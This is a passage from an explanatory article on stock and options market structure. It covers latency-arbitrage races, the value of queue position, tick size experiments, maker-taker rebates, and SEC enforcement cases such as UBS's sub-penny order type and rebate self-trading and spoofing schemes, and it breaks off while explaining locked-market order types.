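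*Sharks in the dark* (2023) found that at least 4 percent of UK dark-pool trading happened at stale prices, and that high-frequency firms were on the profitable side of those trades 96 to 99 percent of the time. An earlier UK estimate put the potential profit at about £4.2 million a year, which is small next to the £60 million from races.

### Other markets and newer estimates

No one appears to have repeated the London study with another exchange's message records. Aquilina and colleagues promised to publish their code and urged other regulators to use it, but most regulators don't collect the messages, and exchanges store them inconsistently. Recent work still relies on the 2015 numbers. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) uses them as the stock-market counterpart to losses from stale prices in automated market makers, which are blockchain programs that quote prices by formula. *Bridging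 the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* (2026) adds races to a simulated order book but uses only public feed data.

Simulations haven't settled the question either. *Testing replication for an agent-based model of market fragmentation and latency arbitrage* (2026) rebuilt a well-known model of a market split between exchanges. Latency arbitrage had mixed effects on the number of trades, as in the original, but the original's jump in the spread at one length of delay did not reappear.

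Futures are the most important gap in the evidence, because prices often move there first. The documentation for a research project called *Automated Trading System* describes trading around US economic announcements from 2019 to 2025. Most of the profit came within the first 200 microseconds on CME and within 30 milliseconds on the German exchange Eurex. This shows that trading early is profitable, but the data don't include messages from traders who lost races, so they can't show how much of the profit came from races.

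The only recent estimate of what futures races cost comes from Mosaic, a trading firm that says it is losing them. According to Global Trading's *Eurex denies getting swamped by “corrupted” messages as HFT dispute escalates*, Mosaic accuses rivals of sending Eurex the opening fragments of orders before they know whether they want to trade, which gains them 3.2 nanoseconds. Mosaic tried the tactic over ten sessions in 2024 and says it won the race for futures on Germany's DAX index 28 percent of the time, up from 7 percent. It puts its lost revenue at €75 million a year. Eurex disputes the claims and says that firms using the speed technique it permits are not breaking its rules. Mosaic has an interest in a high estimate, and it extrapolated from a short test. The €75 million it claims for one firm is about as much as the London study estimated for all races in UK stocks, so either the claim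 is badly inflated or futures races are worth far more than stock races.

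## What is a place at the front of the queue worth?

The London races were over resting orders whose prices had gone stale. High-frequency firms also race to place their own resting orders. Orders waiting at the same price form a queue, and the earliest ones earn more per share, so a firm gains by reaching a new price a few microseconds before its rivals.

### Competing on time instead of price

A firm that wants to trade sooner can usually offer a better price, but only in steps of one tick. Suppose the best buy price is $10.00 and the best sell price is $10.01, so the midpoint is $10.005. One market maker will pay no more than $10.00, half a cent below the midpoint. Another has lower costs and would bid $10.003, but the exchange accepts only whole cents. If it bids $10.01, its order will trade at once against a resting sell order, and it will buy at half a cent above the midpoint instead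 of below it. So it joins the queue at $10.00, behind the first firm, even though it was willing to pay more.

Without the tick, the cheaper firm would get the business and investors would get a better price. Yao and Ye (2018), in *Why Trading Speed Matters*, call the tick's effect queue rationing under price controls. A one-cent minimum spread works like a legal minimum price, so it attracts more market makers than there are customers for them, and time priority decides which ones get the customers.

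In August 2013, for example, Bank of America's stock sold for about $14 to $15, and its spread was almost always one cent. An average of about 47,000 shares waited in the queue on Nasdaq alone, some twenty times the size of the average trade (Moallemi and Yuan, 2016, *A Model for Queue Position Valuation in a Limit Order Book*). Glosten argued in 1994 that a queue should stop growing when the next trader expects to earn nothing from the last place.

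### Why the last order does worse

Suppose ten orders to buy 100 shares each are waiting at $10.00, and the best sell price is $10.01. An investor sells 100 shares. The first order fills, the price doesn't change, and the buyer has paid half a cent less than the midpoint. Then somebody sells 1,000 shares. That sale fills the rest of the queue, the best buy price drops to $9.99, and the best sell price soon falls to $10.00. The midpoint is now $9.995, so everyone who just bought at $10.00 has paid half a cent more than the midpoint.

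The first order in a queue of buy orders trades with the next seller, whatever the size of the sale. The last order trades mainly when a sale is big enough to fill every order ahead of it. Big sales are more likely to come from well-informed traders, so the last order tends to buy just before the price falls.

Say that a harmless fill earns 0.5 cents a share and a fill followed by a price drop loses 0.5 cents. If 80 percent of fills at the front are harmless, the front order earns an average of

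0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3 cents a share.

If only 40 percent are harmless at the back, the last order makes

0.4 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.5 = −0.1 cents a share.

Two orders at the same price may differ only in when they arrived. A trader who expects a harmful fill should stay out of the queue. The break-even place in the queue is the one where half the fills are harmless.

A waiting order moves up the queue as the orders ahead of it trade or leave, and new orders join behind it. These new orders help the one at the front. *A Fokker-Planck description for the queue dynamics of large tick stocks* (2013) explains that the best position is first in a large queue, since the price is unlikely to fall while many shares are still waiting behind. An order alone at its price lacks this protection, so a firm racing to a new price wants to be first and to have others join behind it.

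The race starts when the price changes. If a large purchase takes every share on sale at $10.01, buyers can then bid $10.01, and the queue at that price is empty. The programs that react first get the first places. When traders send an order, they can't know which place it will get, and they may not know afterwards either. *Queuing Uncertainty of Limit Orders* points out that an order can be first in line on its own exchange and still trade second, because the next seller may go to a different exchange.

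### Putting a price on a place

Moallemi and Yuan built a model to value an order at any point in the queue. Its starting point is

order value = probability of a fill × (gain from the spread − loss from adverse selection).

The fill probability falls towards the back of the queue and the adverse selection loss rises, so both make a late order worth less. Earlier models stopped there, treating an order as if only the next trade mattered. Moallemi and Yuan added the value of moving up, by letting three things happen to a waiting buy order:

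- Somebody sells. The sale lowers the estimated value of the stock in proportion to its size. If it is larger than the number of shares ahead, the order fills, and otherwise the order moves up.
- The price jumps. A fall fills the order at a loss. A rise leaves it behind, and its owner cancels it for nothing.
- Traders ahead of the order cancel, and it moves up by a fraction of the distance to the front.

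Cancellations move an order up the queue far more than trades do. Bank of America's stock had more than 80 cancellations for every trade. Without cancellations, an order at the end of an extremely long queue would trade only when the price jumped against it.

In the model, an order at the back of the queue for Bank of America has a 62 percent chance of filling. A filled order gains 0.8 cents a share, which is half the one-cent spread plus the 0.3 cents that Nasdaq paid to resting orders, and loses 0.57 cents to adverse selection. The order is therefore worth 0.62 × (0.80 − 0.57), or about 0.14 cents a share, compared with 0.36 cents for an order at the front.

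To check these figures without relying on the model, Moallemi and Yuan inserted imaginary orders into Nasdaq's records at 1,000 random moments a day for 30 trading days. They put some at the front of the queue and some at the back, followed each one until it would have filled or the price had moved away, and compared the fill price with the midpoint one minute later. All nine securities they tested had spreads close to one cent.

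| Security | Back of queue, simulated (cents a share) | Front of queue, simulated | Gap, simulated | Gap, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of America | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Cisco | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| General Electric | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Intel | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Pfizer | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Ford | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Petrobras | −0.04 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
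| Emerging-markets fund (EEM) | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Developed-markets fund (EFA) | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

Going from the back to the front was worth about a tenth of a cent a share on average, or $1 on an order of 1,000 shares. Moallemi and Yuan describe the model's values as very close to the simulated ones, which is true at the back of the queue but less so for the difference between back and front. For Pfizer and the emerging-markets fund, one estimate of that difference is at least twice the other, so the average is a better summary than any single row of the table.

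The estimates probably understate what a fast firm can earn, because the imaginary orders stayed in the queue until they filled or the price changed, while a real firm can cancel when it sees the queue behind it thinning. The estimates also depend on the payment from Nasdaq. In all nine securities, the adverse selection loss at the back of the queue was more than half a cent, so an order there would have lost money without that payment.

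Another drawback of time priority affects market makers. A market maker that has bought too many shares wants to sell before its rivals do, but it can't get ahead of them at the same price. *Queuing and inventories in limit order markets* finds evidence in futures data that market makers share risk poorly for this reason.

### Which stocks fast traders prefer

A one-cent tick is 0.2 percent of the price of a $5 share and 0.01 percent of the price of a $100 share. If fast firms make their money from queues, they should do more of the quoting in low-priced stocks, where the tick is large relative to the price. Yao and Ye found that as the relative tick size rises, high-frequency traders supply a larger fraction of the resting orders, and the stock becomes less liquid, meaning harder to trade cheaply.

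Yao and Ye found that slower traders tend to offer better prices than fast firms where the tick leaves room. This is evidence against the competing explanation that fast firms do most of the quoting because speed lowers their costs, since firms with lower costs should offer the better prices themselves. In Li, Wang and Ye (2021), high-frequency firms dominate quoting when the spread is stuck at one tick, and slower algorithms dominate when prices can vary more finely. Many slower algorithms work for investors who have to trade anyway. A fund that must buy saves money by bidding slightly more than a market maker would, as long as it pays less than the sell price.

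### The five-cent experiment

The best test of tick size is an experiment that grew out of a concern in Congress about small companies. Some members believed that one-cent ticks had made these companies' shares unprofitable for market makers and so discouraged companies from going public. A 2012 law told the SEC to study the question, and the SEC ordered the exchanges to try a wider tick.

The Tick Size Pilot started on 3 October 2016 with 2,399 stocks of companies worth $3 billion or less. The exchanges assigned 400 stocks at random to each of three test groups and left the rest on the old rules:

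- Group 1 stocks had quotes in steps of five cents, but trades could still happen at other prices.
- Group 2 stocks also had to trade in five-cent steps, with exceptions such as trades at the midpoint.
- Group 3 stocks had a further rule, called trade-at, which mostly stopped private venues from matching an exchange's displayed price.

The exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' regulator, hired the brokerage and research firm Rosenblatt Securities to analyse the results. Its *Assessment of the Plan to Implement a Tick Size Pilot Program* (2018) compares the months before the pilot with the period up to December 2017. The average number of shares waiting at the best prices rose by 335 percent in Group 1, 369 percent in Group 2 and 471 percent in Group 3, against 25 percent in the control group. The change in spreads depended on how wide they had been before the pilot.

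| Spread before the pilot | Spread, Group 1 | Spread, control | Shares at best prices, Group 1 | Shares at best prices, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2.5 cents | +181% | +6% | +434% | +37% |
| 2.5 to 5 cents | +68% | 0% | +411% | +24% |
| 5 to 10 cents | +41% | −12% | +381% | +17% |
| 10 cents or more | −17% | −2% | +110% | +11% |

The first two rows are unsurprising because a stock with a two-cent spread can't keep it when the tick is five cents. In the last row, a wider tick made trading cheaper. When the tick is one cent, a market maker quoting a ten-cent spread risks a rival stepping in front of it by one cent. With a five-cent tick, stepping in front costs five times as much, and Rosenblatt Securities suggests that this made market makers feel safer quoting good prices.

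Most of the extra shares in the queues of Groups 1 and 2 had been spread over five one-cent prices before the pilot and were now gathered at a single price. Rosenblatt Securities found little difference between these groups and the control group in the total number of shares on offer within five or ten cents of the best price. Group 3 did gain shares at every distance from the best price, probably because its trade-at rule pushed traders to display their orders.

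Traders also looked for shorter queues. Exchanges that pay resting orders and charge the other side saw their share of Group 1's volume fall from 65 percent before the pilot to 47 percent during it, while their share in the control group fell only from 64 to 58 percent. The business went to private venues and to exchanges with the opposite fees. Brokers often send customers' orders to these exchanges first because it is cheaper, so a market maker waiting there can trade before an earlier order at the same price on a bigger exchange.

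A five-cent spread also leaves more room to trade inside it, which explains some of the move to private venues. Group 3 is better evidence of what queue position is worth, because the trade-at rule blocked most of that move. In that group, the exchanges that charge resting orders raised their share from under 4 percent to 15 percent. Market makers were giving up a payment and accepting a fee to wait in a shorter queue.

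Rindi and Werner (2019), in *U.S. Tick Size Pilot*, measured who gained by comparing eight weeks of trading before the change with eight weeks after it. In stocks whose spreads had been five cents or less, the cost of a small trade more than doubled. Across all the stocks, the profit left to resting orders after prices had moved rose by about 40 percent, at the expense of investors who traded immediately. Almost all of the increase came from the stocks where the new tick was too wide. Rosenblatt Securities' figures also show market makers' profits rising, with profit per share up 45 percent in Group 1 and 9 percent in the control group. One unnamed firm earned 62 percent of all the market makers' profits in the pilot stocks.

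Rindi and Werner also found that spreads in the control group widened compared with similar stocks outside the pilot, perhaps because market makers moved to the more profitable test stocks. If so, comparing test stocks with control stocks would understate the effect of the wider tick. Rosenblatt Securities, which studied a longer period, found control spreads almost unchanged as a percentage of price, so the widening may not have lasted.

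Neither analysis groups the winning traders by speed. The pilot is good evidence that a coarse tick lengthens queues and makes standing in them more profitable, but the evidence linking this to fast traders comes from Yao and Ye's work.

The SEC let the pilot expire on 28 September 2018 (Maine, 2018, *SEC tick size pilot to expire without fanfare*), and the stocks went back to one-cent ticks. The half-cent tick that the SEC adopted in 2024 would shorten queues instead, though Citadel Securities, a large market maker, has asked for a trial with only 60 stocks first (*Letter to the SEC on Appropriately Calibrating Tick Sizes and Access Fees*, 2026).

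### A fifth of a cent to go first

If a place at the front is worth about a tenth of a cent, some traders will pay a little less than that to get one. Rule 612 of Regulation NMS forbids exchanges and dark pools from accepting or ranking orders priced in fractions of a cent for shares worth at least a dollar. The SEC wanted to keep traders from stepping ahead of a displayed order by an amount too small to matter.

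The Swiss bank UBS ran one of the largest US dark pools, and from June 2010 it offered an order type called PrimaryPegPlus. A buyer set the price as the national best bid plus a chosen percentage of the spread. In an example from UBS's manual, the best bid was $50.00 and the best offer was $50.02, so a buyer who added 10 percent of the spread got an order priced at $50.002. The pool used price-time priority, so this order traded ahead of every order at $50.00. On 1,000 shares, the buyer paid the seller $2 more for this priority.

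At launch the minimum was 1 percent of the spread. UBS decided that was too little and raised it to 10 percent on 3 August 2010, after which one high-frequency firm stopped using the order type. For a stock with a one-cent spread, the change raised the price of going first from a hundredth of a cent a share to a tenth. A tenth of a cent is about the whole value of the front place in Moallemi and Yuan's simulations. The firm's decision is consistent with that estimate, though one firm's decision in a dark pool is weak evidence.

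According to the SEC's order against UBS (2015), the bank's employees began pitching the feature more than three months before launch, almost entirely to market makers and high-frequency firms. When one employee suggested telling every client, the pool's head said he would rather wait for results from two of those firms. Another employee removed the relevant instructions from an email to a prospective client, partly because of an old business dispute. About eight of the roughly 35 firms using the pool at launch never received notice.

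UBS also hid from the fast firms that clients who paid for its trading programs could refuse to trade with anyone it had classed as "non-natural". That list was made up largely or entirely of market makers and high-frequency traders. One firm on it was a customer for PrimaryPegPlus. In March 2011, UBS gave that firm a spreadsheet showing which of the firm's recent trades had been against retail investors, to encourage it to send more orders. UBS employees had discussed telling the firm it was classed as non-natural and decided not to.

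Stepping ahead by a fraction of a cent gives the seller a better price and lets buyers compete on price again, which the tick had prevented. *Sub Penny and Queue Jumping* finds that the practice is more common where the tick is large relative to the share price, and that it is associated with better conditions in the public order book, especially for large companies. This correlation may arise because traders jump queues more often in stocks that already trade well. The practice hurts buyers already waiting at $50.00. If anyone can go ahead of them for almost nothing, they have less reason to post an order at all.

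SEC examiners found PrimaryPegPlus during an inspection, and UBS withdrew it on 11 March 2011. The SEC concluded that UBS had accepted hundreds of millions of sub-penny orders since 2008, some through an older order type and tens of millions through software faults, while stating in its filings that the pool took only whole-cent prices. It also found that UBS had broken the law by failing to tell all its clients about PrimaryPegPlus. In January 2015 UBS settled without admitting or denying the findings, paying a $12 million penalty and giving up about $2.5 million in profits and interest. The order charged only UBS, not the firms that had used PrimaryPegPlus.

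## What do traders do when exchanges pay them for resting orders?

The largest US stock exchanges use maker-taker pricing, in which the owner of a resting order (the maker) gets a rebate when the order trades, and the trader whose order hits it (the taker) pays a fee. At the start of 2015, Nasdaq charged takers 30 cents per 100 shares, paid makers about 29 and kept the remaining cent, according to UNSW BusinessThink's *Stock exchange rebates*.

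A US exchange may charge at most 0.3 cents a share for trading against its best displayed price in a stock priced at a dollar or more. The SEC capped these access fees in 2005, as part of Regulation NMS, because the trade-through rule steers orders to whichever exchange displays the best price. Without the cap, an exchange could display a price one cent better than its rivals and charge heavily for access to it.

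### Two rebates and no spread

Suppose a market maker has an order to buy 100 shares at $10.00, and somebody sells to it. The best buy price then falls to $9.99 and the best sell price to $10.00. The firm places an order alongside the other sellers at $10.00 and sells its 100 shares to the next buyer.

A trading firm that buys 100 shares and sells them at the same price earns nothing from the spread. But if both of its orders were resting, at Nasdaq's 2015 rates it collects a 29-cent rebate on each, or 58 cents in total. The two traders on the other side pay 60 cents in fees, and the exchange keeps the remaining two cents. Traders call this strategy rebate capture.

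The risk is that the price keeps falling. If the firm gives up and sells to a waiting buyer at $9.99, it loses a dollar on the shares and pays a 30-cent fee. After subtracting the 29 cents it earned on the purchase, it loses $1.01 in total. If these are the only two outcomes, the firm must get out at $10.00 about 64 percent of the time to break even, so rebate capture depends on queue position.

A firm that earns the one-cent spread on 100 shares makes $1.58, more than a third of it from rebates. Rebates also encourage traders to leave orders at the back of the queue, which in Moallemi and Yuan's simulations would have lost money without the payments.

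### Why an exchange gives most of its fee away

Guedj and Zhang trace maker-taker fees to Island, an electronic market that introduced them in 1997 to compete with Nasdaq. Rebates attract resting orders, and those at good prices attract the traders who pay fees. After 2005, the trade-through rule strengthened exchanges' incentive to attract resting orders by protecting displayed prices.

Displayed orders can earn an exchange money even if they never trade. US exchanges share the revenue from the public price stream, half of it allotted for quoting and half for trading. They received more than $300 million from this pool in 2024, according to SEC figures cited in *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges* (Gayed, 2026).

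Some exchanges, called inverted venues, instead charge makers and pay takers. These were the exchanges that gained business during the tick size pilot, because takers try them first to get the payment, according to Markets Media.

The table compares the two kinds of exchange when both display a best bid of $10.00 and a best offer of $10.01. The maker-taker column uses Nasdaq's 2015 rates, and the inverted column uses invented but plausible ones. All amounts are in cents a share.

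| | Maker-taker exchange | Inverted exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Quoted spread | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Taker, each trade | pays 0.30 | receives 0.15 |
| Maker, each trade | receives 0.29 | pays 0.20 |
| Taker's cost to buy and then sell | 1.60 | 0.70 |
| Maker's income from buying and then selling | 1.58 | 0.60 |

The quoted spreads are identical, but trading immediately costs more than twice as much on the maker-taker exchange as on the inverted one. The national best price leaves out fees, so the trade-through rule treats the two exchanges' quotes as equal. Fees also let market makers compete in steps smaller than the one-cent tick. A firm willing to accept 0.6 cents instead of 1.58 can't quote a narrower spread, but it can move to an inverted exchange and trade sooner.

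### The Toronto test

In 2011 the economists James Angel, Lawrence Harris and Chester Spatt argued that rebates should not affect the cost of trading, and that only the part of the fee the exchange keeps should matter. If an exchange charges takers more and gives the money to makers, makers can afford to quote better prices, and competition forces them to do so until the better price exactly offsets the higher fee.

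This argument may not hold in real markets, for two reasons. Makers can't improve a price by 0.29 cents if the tick is a full cent. Many small investors pay their broker a flat commission, or none, so they see the better price but not the higher fee.

The main test comes from the Toronto Stock Exchange, which until October 2005 charged takers 2 basis points of a trade's value and makers nothing. It then switched the stocks that were also listed on Nasdaq or the American Stock Exchange to a taker fee of 0.4 Canadian cents a share and a maker rebate of 0.275 cents. Other stocks stayed on the old system, with a taker fee of about 1.8 basis points. Malinova and Park (2015), in *Subsidizing Liquidity*, used records that identified each trader. They paired 65 of the switched companies with similar ones that hadn't switched, and compared the two months before the change with the two months after.

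The switch also changed how much the exchange kept. Its new margin of 0.125 cents a share was higher than the old 1.8 basis points for stocks priced below $6.875 and lower for stocks above that price. Malinova and Park therefore set apart 22 stocks, priced between $4.36 and $12.05, for which the exchange's margin had hardly changed on average. Any effect in those stocks had to come from how the fee was divided.

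Spreads in the 22 stocks narrowed by 11 basis points, but Malinova and Park found that the cost of trading immediately did not change once they included the taker's fee for buying and for selling. The narrowing was roughly the size of the fee increase. For a share priced at $6.875, the taker's fee rose from 1.8 to 5.8 basis points, which adds eight basis points to the cost of buying and selling. In stocks where the exchange kept more than before, the full cost of trading went up.

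The number of shares on offer at the best prices also rose, as the exchange had wanted. But traders used market orders more often, which the simple theory doesn't predict, and prices moved less after each trade, which means that makers were losing less to informed traders. Flat commissions would explain both. For a customer who pays $9.99 a trade, trading immediately has become cheaper, even though somebody else now pays a higher fee. Malinova and Park couldn't see commissions, but they identified 337 probable retail accounts from their trading patterns, and those accounts did shift from limit orders to market orders. Malinova and Park found no evidence that retail traders' total costs had risen to pay for other people's rebates.

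Malinova and Park's study is the cleanest test available because the exchange's margin stayed constant. Studies of fee changes in the United States and Switzerland found that splitting the fee differently had no effect on quoted spreads, but Malinova and Park point out that the exchange's margin also changed in those cases. Their sample is small and covers four months on an exchange whose brokers had few alternatives, so it can't show what happens when a broker chooses among a dozen exchanges with different rebates.

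In a February 2015 trial, Nasdaq cut its fee in 14 stocks from 30 cents per 100 shares to 5 cents, and its rebate from about 29 cents to 4 cents. According to UNSW BusinessThink's account of the trial, high rebates had attracted useful market makers, but also traders trying to profit from the fee structure itself.

### The broker's rebate and the customer's order

The exchange pays the rebate to the broker that sent the order, and many brokers keep it. These brokers therefore have a reason to send customers' limit orders to the exchange with the highest rebate, which usually also charges the highest taker fee.

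Suppose Hana's broker sends her order to buy 100 shares at $10.00 to the maker-taker exchange in the table. Other buyers are waiting at $10.00 on the inverted exchange. A broker with a small sell order sends it there to receive 15 cents per 100 shares instead of paying 30. Sellers reach Hana mainly after filling the buy orders at cheaper venues, and by then the price is often about to fall. If the price rises instead, her order goes unfilled. Her broker earns 29 cents when she trades, and her statement doesn't show what the choice of exchange cost her.

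Battalio, Corwin and Jennings (2016), in *Can Brokers Have It All?*, found retail brokers that seemed to sell their customers' market orders to dealers and send the limit orders to venues with large rebates. Using both a private set of limit orders and a broad sample of US trades, they found that limit orders did worse on several measures at venues with higher fees and rebates. The result is a correlation across venues, but one would expect it if takers try the expensive exchanges last.

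Brokers could offset some of the harm to customers as a group by using rebates to lower commissions, but customers who place limit orders would still bear the cost of bad fills.

### Trading with oneself

Maker-taker pricing normally discourages fake trades because the fee is larger than the rebate. Someone who buys 100 shares from himself on Nasdaq collects a 29-cent rebate and pays a 30-cent fee, so he loses a cent. In 2021, two friends with retail accounts found a way to collect the rebate while someone else paid the fee.

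Suyun Gu ran a nutritional supplement business and had once developed trading systems. On 18 February 2021, Robinhood's head, Vlad Tenev, testified to a congressional committee about the surge in "meme stocks" such as GameStop. Fortune (2021) reported that Tenev's remark about free options trading gave Gu the idea. If Robinhood charged customers nothing for options, it wasn't passing on exchanges' taker fees. Gu opened a Robinhood account the next day and told his friend Yong Lee about the plan.

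According to the SEC's September 2021 complaint against them, each trade needed two brokers. One passed rebates and fees on to its customers. The other passed on neither and sent its orders to wholesale market makers, firms that handle retail brokers' orders in bulk. Gu placed a resting order through the first broker, then the opposite order through the second, whose wholesaler sent it to the same exchange, where it traded against his resting order.

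The exchange charged takers 50 cents per options contract and paid makers up to 53 cents, adding three cents of its own to attract orders. For each contract, the money moved as follows:

- The wholesaler paid the 50-cent fee.
- The exchange added 3 cents.
- Gu's first broker kept 10 cents of the rebate.
- Gu received the other 43 cents.

If he had traded with himself through the first broker alone, he would have received 43 cents and paid 50. The scheme made money only because the free broker's wholesaler covered the fee.

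On 4 March Gu placed an order to sell 500 put options on Rocket Companies, which would pay off only if the stock fell below $5 by June. The stock closed that day at $26.86. Eight seconds after placing the order, he placed an order to buy the options through his other account. The orders traded with each other, earning him a $215 rebate. He then reversed the trade, resting the buy order this time, and collected another $215. The sequence took 35 seconds and left him with no position.

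He chose nearly worthless options so that nobody else would want to trade them. Other traders would leave his resting order alone, and the wholesaler would pass his second order to an exchange instead of taking the other side.

The brokers froze both men's accounts on 4 March, and Lee stopped. Gu moved to other brokers, traded through the accounts of a relative and friends, and used virtual private servers to hide that one person controlled them all. By mid-April he had made about 11,430 trades with himself and collected at least $1.37 million in rebates, keeping about $669,000 after commissions and fees. The wholesalers presumably paid nearly all of the taker fees on the 2.6 million contracts he traded in the first two weeks, which come to roughly $1.3 million at 50 cents a contract.

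Gu told SEC staff that trading with oneself was illegal only if the trader meant to manipulate the market or create a false one. He testified that rebates existed to promote liquidity and that he had intended to trade against himself. The SEC argued that his trades distorted the reported volume in these options and drew in other traders. A federal judge in New Jersey ruled for the SEC without a trial on 6 September 2024, as Perera (2024) reported in *SEC Wins Suit Against Trader Who Reaped 'Maker-Taker' Fees*. The court later ordered Gu to pay $1.3 million, about half of it as a penalty, according to Investment Executive. Lee settled in 2021 without admitting or denying the allegations, agreeing to give up his $51,334 profit and pay a $25,000 penalty.

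### The 390-order limit

In an earlier case, professional traders got around a rule meant to stop them from being treated as ordinary customers. Several US options exchanges let ordinary customers' orders trade ahead of professionals' orders at the same price, and mostly charge those customers no transaction fees. Anyone who isn't a broker but averages more than 390 options orders a day (one per minute of the trading day) in any month of a quarter counts as a professional for the next quarter.

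The brothers Behruz and Shahryar Afshar and their broker, Richard Kenny, traded through a company called Fineline, which averaged around 4,000 orders a day in the last quarter of 2011. When the exchanges labelled Fineline a professional in January 2012, the three men moved their trading to a second company, Makino. Makino had been labelled a professional at the end of 2011, but it had been almost idle that quarter, so it regained customer status just as Fineline lost it. Fineline then sat idle for a quarter and became a customer again in time for the next switch.

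To prevent this trick, the exchanges already required brokers to add up the orders from all accounts with the same owner. The brothers therefore told the brokerage that each company belonged to a different twin, although Behruz controlled and profited from both companies. They avoided more than $2 million in fees between 2010 and 2012, according to the SEC's *Order Making Findings and Imposing Remedial Sanctions and a Cease-and-Desist Order* (2016).

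Customer status also made a second scheme affordable. The Philadelphia options exchange, PHLX, offered a hidden order type called all-or-none, which trades only if it can fill completely. PHLX charged professionals, but not customers, for cancelling these orders. Behruz learned about all-or-none orders when some of his own resting orders, which he had expected to earn rebates, traded at once against them and cost him a fee.

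In October 2012, the best buy order for an option on Ford stock was at 7 cents and the best sell order was at 9 cents. Kenny placed hidden orders to sell at 8 cents, each for ten contracts. He then placed a visible order to buy one contract at 8 cents. It was too small to trade with the hidden orders, but it raised the best buy price. Other traders placed buy orders at 8 cents to join what looked like a new queue, and those orders immediately bought all 180 of Kenny's hidden contracts. Two seconds later he cancelled the visible order, which was a spoof.

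Kenny collected $46.80 in rebates on that trade, and the traders who had expected to earn rebates paid fees instead. The tactic also worked on a market-making firm's algorithm later that month. The algorithm joined a one-contract order in General Electric options with an order for 130 contracts, and bought all 130 from Kenny at once. A trader at the firm noticed, and her supervisor complained to PHLX the same day.

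The scheme earned just over $204,000 in rebates. It ended in January 2013, when PHLX stopped using maker-taker pricing for customer orders. The SEC brought its case in December 2015, and the three men settled the following June without admitting or denying the findings. They paid more than $1.89 million in total, and the SEC barred Behruz Afshar and Kenny from the securities industry (*Options Traders Fined and Barred for Spoofing and Order Mismarking*, 2016).

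### Three attempts to change the fees

In December 2018 the SEC ordered an experiment on stock exchange fees that would cut the fee cap to 0.1 cents a share for one group of stocks, ban rebates for another, and compare both with stocks under the old rules. The results would have shown whether brokers route customers' orders differently when exchanges can't pay them rebates. NYSE, Nasdaq and Cboe sued, and in June 2020 the federal appeals court in Washington struck the experiment down, ruling that the SEC couldn't impose such costs just to find out whether there was a problem to regulate. The United States still has no large controlled test of a ban on rebates.

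On 18 September 2024 the SEC lowered the fee cap from 0.3 cents a share to 0.1 cents and adopted a half-cent tick for some stocks. The lower cap goes with the smaller tick because, with a half-cent spread and the old 0.3-cent fee, a taker would pay 1.1 cents a share to buy and sell, more than half of it in fees. The SEC also required exchanges to set fees and rebates that traders can work out at the time of a trade. Exchanges had often based them on a firm's volume for the whole month.

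A lower cap would shrink rebates, because an exchange that collects 0.1 cents can't keep paying out 0.29 without using other income. But it wouldn't have stopped Gu or the Afshars, since the cap covers stocks and they traded options. The fee Gu avoided was 50 cents on a contract for 100 shares, or 0.5 cents a share, which was already above the stock cap.

Cboe and others challenged the new rules in the same appeals court, and this time the SEC won, on 14 October 2025. Two weeks later it postponed the lower cap and the smaller tick to November 2026 to give firms time to prepare. In February 2026 the exchange MEMX asked the SEC to keep the old cap for stocks that would stay on a one-cent tick and set a 0.15-cent cap for the others. On 11 June 2026 the SEC's *Order Granting Temporary Exemptive Relief* (2026) postponed both changes to November 2027, citing the number of other system changes firms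 faced. It did not rule on MEMX's request.

The SEC proposed repealing the trade-through rule on the same day, which could change the case for a cap. If brokers no longer have to respect every exchange's best price, they can avoid an exchange that charges too much. SIFMA, the brokers' association, warned in its *Supplemental Request for Immediate Extension* that firms might spend money preparing for a cap that the SEC would then drop. But repeal would not solve the problem that Battalio, Corwin and Jennings identified. A broker would still earn more by sending a customer's resting order to the exchange with the highest rebate, and that rebate could grow without a cap on fees.

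SEC chairman Paul Atkins announced in *Statement Regarding Minimum Pricing Increments And Access Fee Caps* that he had told staff to review the fee cap and the tick size by the end of 2026 (Atkins, 2026). In October, Jamie Selway, the SEC's director of trading and markets, said that a decision on the trade-through rule was likely in the first quarter of 2027 and that recommendations on fees and ticks would come with it (Gayed). The cap is still 0.3 cents.

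## How did a ban on locked markets produce special order types?

A firm that wants to buy at $10.01 while another exchange is offering shares at $10.01 can either buy those shares and pay the taker fee or rest its own order at $10.01 and collect a rebate if a seller comes. At Nasdaq's 2015 rates, buying at once costs $10.0130 a share and waiting costs $10.0071, so the firm would often rather wait. But if its exchange displays the order, the best buy price on one exchange equals the best sell price on another. This is called a locked market, and SEC rules require exchanges to prevent it. The exchanges therefore built order types that wait at the locking price without displaying it, and these gave some traders better places in the queue than others.

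### What the two rules were for

The trade-through rule bars trades at worse prices than another exchange displays. It protects only the best price on each exchange, and only for orders of at least the standard trading size. The SEC expected traders to display more limit orders if nobody could bypass them, and it wanted investors who trade immediately to get the best price on any exchange.

The locked-market provision is Rule 610(d) in the SEC's older documents and Rule 610(e) now. Exchanges enforce it through their own rules, which also cover crossed markets, where the best buy price on one exchange is above the best sell price on another. Before 2005, links between markets were poor and locked markets were becoming more common, partly because of rebates. According to the SEC, some in the industry believed that certain electronic markets deliberately locked other markets' prices instead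 of sending orders to them. The trader on the other side then had to pay the fee. The SEC decided that whoever displayed a price first should get the trade.

The provision restricts only what an exchange displays, so a hidden order may still rest and trade at the locking price.

### One buy order at $10.01

Suppose the national best buy price is $10.00 and the best sell price is $10.01, with 100 shares for sale at that price on exchange A. Lena sends exchange B an order to buy 1,000 shares at $10.01 and tells B not to forward it. Nobody on B is selling at $10.01, so the order can't trade, and B may not display it at that price. ThinkAdvisor's *'Hide Not Slide' Orders Were Slippery and Hidden* (2015) uses the same prices to explain this problem.

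B can reject the order, which leaves Lena with no place in any queue. It can also reprice the order to $10.00 and raise it later, a method called price sliding. Or it can show the order at $10.00 while secretly treating it as an order at $10.01. Direct Edge, which ran two electronic markets, called its version of this last method Hide Not Slide.

| | Price sliding | Hide Not Slide |
|---|---|---|
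| Price on display while A's offer remains | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| Most the order can pay in the meantime | $10.00 | $10.01 |
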